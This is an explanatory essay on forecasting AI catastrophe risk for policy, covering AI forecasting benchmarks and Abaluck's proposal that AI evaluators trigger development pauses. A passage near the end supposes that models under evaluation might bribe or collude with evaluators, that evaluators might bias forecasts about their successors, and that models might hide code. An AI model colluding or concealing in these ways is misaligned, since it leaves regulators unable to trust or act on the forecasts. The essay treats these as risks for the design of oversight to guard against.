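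FRI's chief executive thinks forecasts of what a policy would achieve are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, but that fitting them to decision-makers' needs is one of the field's big unsolved problems. FRI says its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the forecasts made anyone more careful. In one public example, FRI's 2022 tournament helped inspire a funder's call for better tests of AI systems. The forecasters had predicted that AI would soon master most of the existing tests, a useful prediction but not a policy-relative one.

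The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tried to tie forecasts more closely to decisions. In February 2026 it launched a competition that gave entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template like the briefs that political leaders receive. Entrants had to set out the options and recommend one. The organiser thinks that policy advice consists of two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how an action would change that, and that policy reports rarely state either clearly.

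The competition drew 29 entries, and they didn't all recommend restraint. A forecast of danger can persuade people to arm themselves as well as to slow down. One entry proposed ways to prevent deaths from outbreaks linked to AI, while another argued that a country should build its own capability for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### A test of the two kinds of forecast

None of these studies gave a single probability of catastrophe to one group of decision-makers and forecasts under different policies to another. An experiment that did so could use most of Friedman and colleagues' method.

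Suppose officials read about a company that is about to release a powerful AI system. A catastrophe would kill a million people. The government could impose a six-month delay, but this would also postpone a new medicine, and 10,000 people would die as a result. Each official judges two such cases, one in which the delay works well and one in which it barely helps. The cases have different background stories and appear in random order.

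| Group | Delay works well | Delay barely helps |
|---|---|---|
| No number | "The danger is serious" | "The danger is serious" |
| Headline | 20% risk | 20% risk |
| Headline with remedy in words | 20% risk, which a delay would greatly reduce | 20% risk, which a delay would barely reduce |
| Policy-relative | 5% with a delay, 25% without | 19.7% with a delay, 20.1% without |

The headline probability is 20% in both cases because the forecasters give the delay a 25% chance of happening. The delay is clearly worth the loss of 10,000 lives if it works well and prevents 200,000 expected deaths, but not if it barely helps and prevents only 4,000.

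Experimenters should score the officials on whether they choose correctly, not on how often they choose the delay. Suppose the delay works in half the cases and barely helps in the other half. If 60% of the officials shown the headline probability choose the delay in each case, they are right 60% of the time when it works and 40% when it barely helps, or 50% overall. If 85% of those shown policy-relative forecasts choose the delay when it works and 25% when it barely helps, they are right 80% of the time overall. But the second group chooses the delay less often, 55% of the time compared with 60%, so an experimenter who counted cautious choices would wrongly conclude that the headline probability worked better.

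The experiment includes a group that is told about the remedy only in words because research on fear appeals suggests that any mention of an effective remedy might help. If officials in this group choose as well as those in the policy-relative group, governments could do without the extra percentages, which are expensive to produce and easy to misquote.

Besides the choice itself, the experimenters should ask three further questions:

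- **What is the risk if the government does nothing?** Officials in the headline group who answer 20% have mistaken an average for a forecast of inaction.
- **Can anything the government does change the outcome?** This measures resignation, which the AI studies left out.
- **What did the forecast say?** The experimenters should ask this again a month later, to see whether people remember the percentage and forget the condition.

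Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 with a remedy and 0.21 without one, and the difference of 0.22 is a rough guide to the effect to expect. An experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, or about 330 per group here. Four groups would require about 1,320 officials, fewer than the 1,894 in Friedman's later study.

The experimenters could add a case in which the delay raises the risk, with a 35% chance of catastrophe if the government imposes it and 15% if it doesn't. The overall risk would still be 20%. Officials who wanted the delay anyway would be responding to the word "delay" rather than to the forecast.

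An invented case can't reproduce the pressure from voters, donors and rival countries, and its percentages are correct by definition, whereas real forecasts may be badly wrong. A competition like the Swift Centre's could add some realism. Its organisers could give half the entrants headline forecasts and the other half forecasts under each option, then ask judges who don't know which forecasts each entrant received to rate the advice. With only 29 entries, they would detect only a very large difference, so they would need to pool results from several rounds.

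## Conditional forecasts by AI models, and rules triggered by them

Policy-relative forecasts have taken a lot of time and money because people had to make them. The median participant in the 2024 nuclear study spent nine hours on it. Hiring superforecasters for a single problem used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). AI is now bringing the cost down. In an earlier essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast was 7%, cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system's forecast was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. At $8 each, forecasts of the risk with and without each of 20 policies, for three dates, would cost $960.

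AI models' forecasts are also good on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the two are statistically indistinguishable. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance, whereas a year earlier they had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

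*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that nobody has checked whether the top AI systems are forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions while relying heavily on market-based trackers. The objection matters more for catastrophes because there is no heavily traded market on extinction for an AI system to copy.

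### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models, on 11 September 2026. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, with only one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

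The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September with those of FRI's human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population.

| By | From AI: models | From AI: experts | From any cause: models | From any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | no figure given |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
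| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

AIRO also forecasts how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Each model forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk for higher and lower scores. In September, the median forecast for the top score on 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times the headline forecast. That would raise the risk from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

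The headline risk already includes the chance of fast progress, so 1.42 understates the gap in risk between fast and slow progress. If the 75th percentile is typical of the faster half of possible futures, the slower half must have about 0.58 times the headline risk for the two halves to average to the headline. The faster half would then be about 2.4 times as dangerous as the slower half. FRI's human experts gave a more than twelvefold gap between slow and rapid progress by 2030, but those scenarios are much further apart than a high and a low score six months from now.

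FRI's white paper on AIRO also presents forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, which would be more useful to a regulator, but the institute calls them preliminary.

### Can AI models predict the effect of an action?

AI models that are good at ordinary forecasting questions may not be as good at conditional ones. Alexander reports that FRI tested this about a year before his November 2026 essay and found the models significantly worse at conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. They wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of an average smart person. FRI is working on a benchmark that should give a better answer within a few months.

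Causal forecasts are even harder because the forecaster has to allow for common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations. Estimating the risk for each would exhaust a person, but an AI system could do it if someone paid for the extra computation. At least one company tries something like this, according to Alexander, though nobody has studied how well it works.

Researchers can check a causal forecast only if they can see what would have happened otherwise, which is possible in a computer game. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a report on a game of Freeciv, in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. The researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as making a civilisation a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the game run on. For all nine models, forecasts that accounted for the change were on average slightly closer to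 the result than forecasts that ignored it.

In a separate check, Lee and colleagues graded Opus 4.5's forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, on which lower is better. The model scored 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with an empty one. When the condition was the change to a republic, it scored 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, not a full test.

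A larger test followed in October. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 Freeciv worlds, eleven AI models and eleven kinds of change, each paired with a placebo that should make almost no difference. Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they were poor at predicting the size. The test's measure of this is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects)

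A forecaster who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.65 to −0.08, and their forecasts moved about as much for placebos as for real changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, but nobody can write such a manual for AI treaties.

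Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, but until there is better evidence, a minister should trust an AI model more on whether a treaty would lower the risk than on how much. The minister could also ask for a placebo forecast, which compares the risk with and without a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new name for the regulator. If the model forecasts that the new name would cut the risk by two percentage points, its forecast of a two-point cut from the treaty is very weak evidence that the treaty would help.

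### Finding the questions worth asking

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could produce the kind of indicators that the conditional trees study got from expert interviews. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave eight models up to ten news articles on each. The models had to write a *crux*, a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day window and shift beliefs about the main one. A separate AI system then worked out when and how each crux had resolved.

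CruxBench scores a crux by how far the main question's market price moved from the day before the crux resolved to the day after, using the same divergence that the trees study used for value of information. Unlike that study, CruxBench measures how much people actually changed their minds. A crux that nobody can resolve scores zero.

| Source of the crux | Average score, in bits | Equivalent move from a price of 50% |
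|---|---|---|
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | to 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | to 57% |
| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than a random moment. The hindsight score is an unfair target because some of the largest price moves came from events nobody could have foreseen. More capable models wrote better cruxes (the correlation was 0.90), so newer models may do better.

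Small differences in wording could greatly change a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market was on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest *and charge* one. The arrests moved the market, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, after traders had already reacted, so DeepSeek's scored 0.002 bits.

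Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news may have moved prices at the same time. The method also needs an actively traded market on the main question, so it can't be used to judge a model's cruxes about extinction.

### Abaluck's proposal

The economist Jason Abaluck wants to build forecasts by AI models into regulation. Many existing proposals wait until a test shows that an AI system has a dangerous ability. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, argues that such tests may measure the wrong ability, or detect the right one too late. His proposal works as follows:

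1. A government agency or its contractor builds several *evaluators*, forecasting systems based on different AI models, and checks their accuracy against human forecasters.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, plus explanations that the regulator alone can read.
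3. Each evaluator separately forecasts specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the company's research or planned release goes ahead.
4. A rule fixed in advance combines these forecasts into one figure, for instance by taking the largest of the risks.
5. If the figure passes a threshold, development of the most advanced models pauses and people carry out an audit. Work resumes after the forecast risk of resuming has stayed down for a fixed period.

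The questions have to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the evaluators assume that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards. They then forecast the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

Suppose four evaluators forecast the probability of a disaster of that size within 12 months. The rule imposes a pause when their median forecast rises above 1% and lifts it once the median has stayed below 1% for eight weeks.

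| Week | Assumption | Four forecasts | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work continues | 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.9% | 0.4% | No action |
| 10 | Work continues | 0.6%, 1.1%, 1.5%, 3.0% | 1.3% | Pause and audit |
| 16 | Work resumes with new safeguards | 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.6% | 0.7% | Eight-week count starts |
| 24 | The same | unchanged | 0.7% | Work resumes |

This rule wouldn't work with a headline probability. Suppose the risk is 2% if work continues and zero if it stops, and the evaluators think a pause is 60% likely. Their headline probability is then 0.4 × 2%, or 0.8%, which is below the threshold, so the rule doesn't trigger the pause they had factored in. If a pause did start, the headline probability would fall towards zero because of it, and the rule would let the same dangerous work resume.

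### How the trigger could fail

The pause could come too late if the forecasts that trigger it underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI systems have made the same mistake. Alexander mentions that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI has since solved one of these problems.

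AI forecasts can also cause false alarms. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested AI models on data with accelerating growth that may end in collapse, as in epidemics and housing bubbles. More capable models made worse long-range forecasts because they raised their high-end estimates along with the trend. One model's output mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, but its forecast still followed the trend and was too high by a factor of about seven million. The usual yes-or-no questions didn't reveal the problem. An evaluator tracking the rise of AI capabilities would be working with curves of this kind.

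Abaluck would first test evaluators on things that happen often, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and minor security breaches. He would add occasional forecasts by superforecasters until AI matched them. AI matched them on ForecastBench a month after he wrote, but apparently has not yet done so on conditional questions. A record on frequent events would help, but it takes roughly a thousand forecasts of 1% to show that such events happen 1% of the time and not 2%. Accurate forecasts of release dates are also weak evidence of skill at forecasting epidemics.

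Companies would have a strong motive to mislead the evaluators. Abaluck points out that if a company lowers its forecast risk by working more carefully, the rule has worked. Against deliberate concealment, he proposes audits, large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. These measures would be better at deterring a company from deleting records than from never writing them down. Its staff could also fill their research notes with reassurance meant for the evaluators, and it would be hard to prove that they didn't believe what they wrote.

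The evaluators may also share errors. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers one question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of AI researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions. If four evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, all four will miss it 0.16% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they learned the same mistake from the same documents. Abaluck wants evaluators of varied origin, but two companies built all four of AIRO's original models.

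An AI model might also have a stake in the forecast, for instance if it is judging its own successor or a rival company's system. Abaluck worries that models under evaluation could offer evaluators something in return for a misleading forecast. He would keep companies from knowing which evaluators the regulator uses, and respond harshly to any sign of communication between the two. He concedes that nobody can entirely prevent a model from hiding code, and wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts. A regulator could also give evaluators records of a project it knows is dangerous and see which of them report a low risk, although this works only if they can't tell it is a test.

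Abaluck leaves the threshold to later work, except to say that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. That is a very high bar, a thousand times AIRO's 0.01% forecast of an AI catastrophe within 12 months, even though such a catastrophe is less severe than extinction. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% over the next decade, spread evenly, gives it only about 1% a year.

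How a regulator combines the risks also matters. If three unrelated disasters each have a 0.8% chance, the largest risk is below a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.4%.

### An agreed rule or a fresh argument each time

No government appears to have adopted a rule like this, but Britain's response to COVID-19 suggests what such a rule might add. In March 2020, officials took ten days to change course after scientific advisers had seen projections of overwhelmed hospitals. If ministers had agreed in February to suppress the virus as soon as projected hospital demand exceeded capacity, restrictions might have started nearly two weeks earlier. But ministers might have argued that a worst-case projection didn't count, so the rule would have needed to specify which projection to use.

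Somebody still has to persuade a government to adopt the rule, although sceptics may accept it more readily than an immediate pause, as with a warning-sign trigger. Once the forecast passes the threshold, work stops by default, and anyone who wants it to continue has to get the rule changed in public. Governments can change it, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would press them to. A threshold can also make companies less cautious when their forecasts are below it. A company with a forecast of 0.9% could tell worried employees that the regulator considers its work safe.

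The rule Abaluck describes doesn't take into account whether a pause would help. He accepts that forecasts with and without a particular measure would be more relevant to the decision, but expects them to depend heavily on the measure's details. He thinks the conditional risk shows that some action is needed, but not which one. If a pause in one country let less careful developers abroad take the lead, the rule could reliably make things worse. A government could add the condition that most evaluators also forecast a lower risk with the pause than without it. Evaluators would then need to predict only the direction of the effect, which most models in the Freeciv tests did better than chance. For a decision this large, though, the regulator should also put the question to human forecasters.
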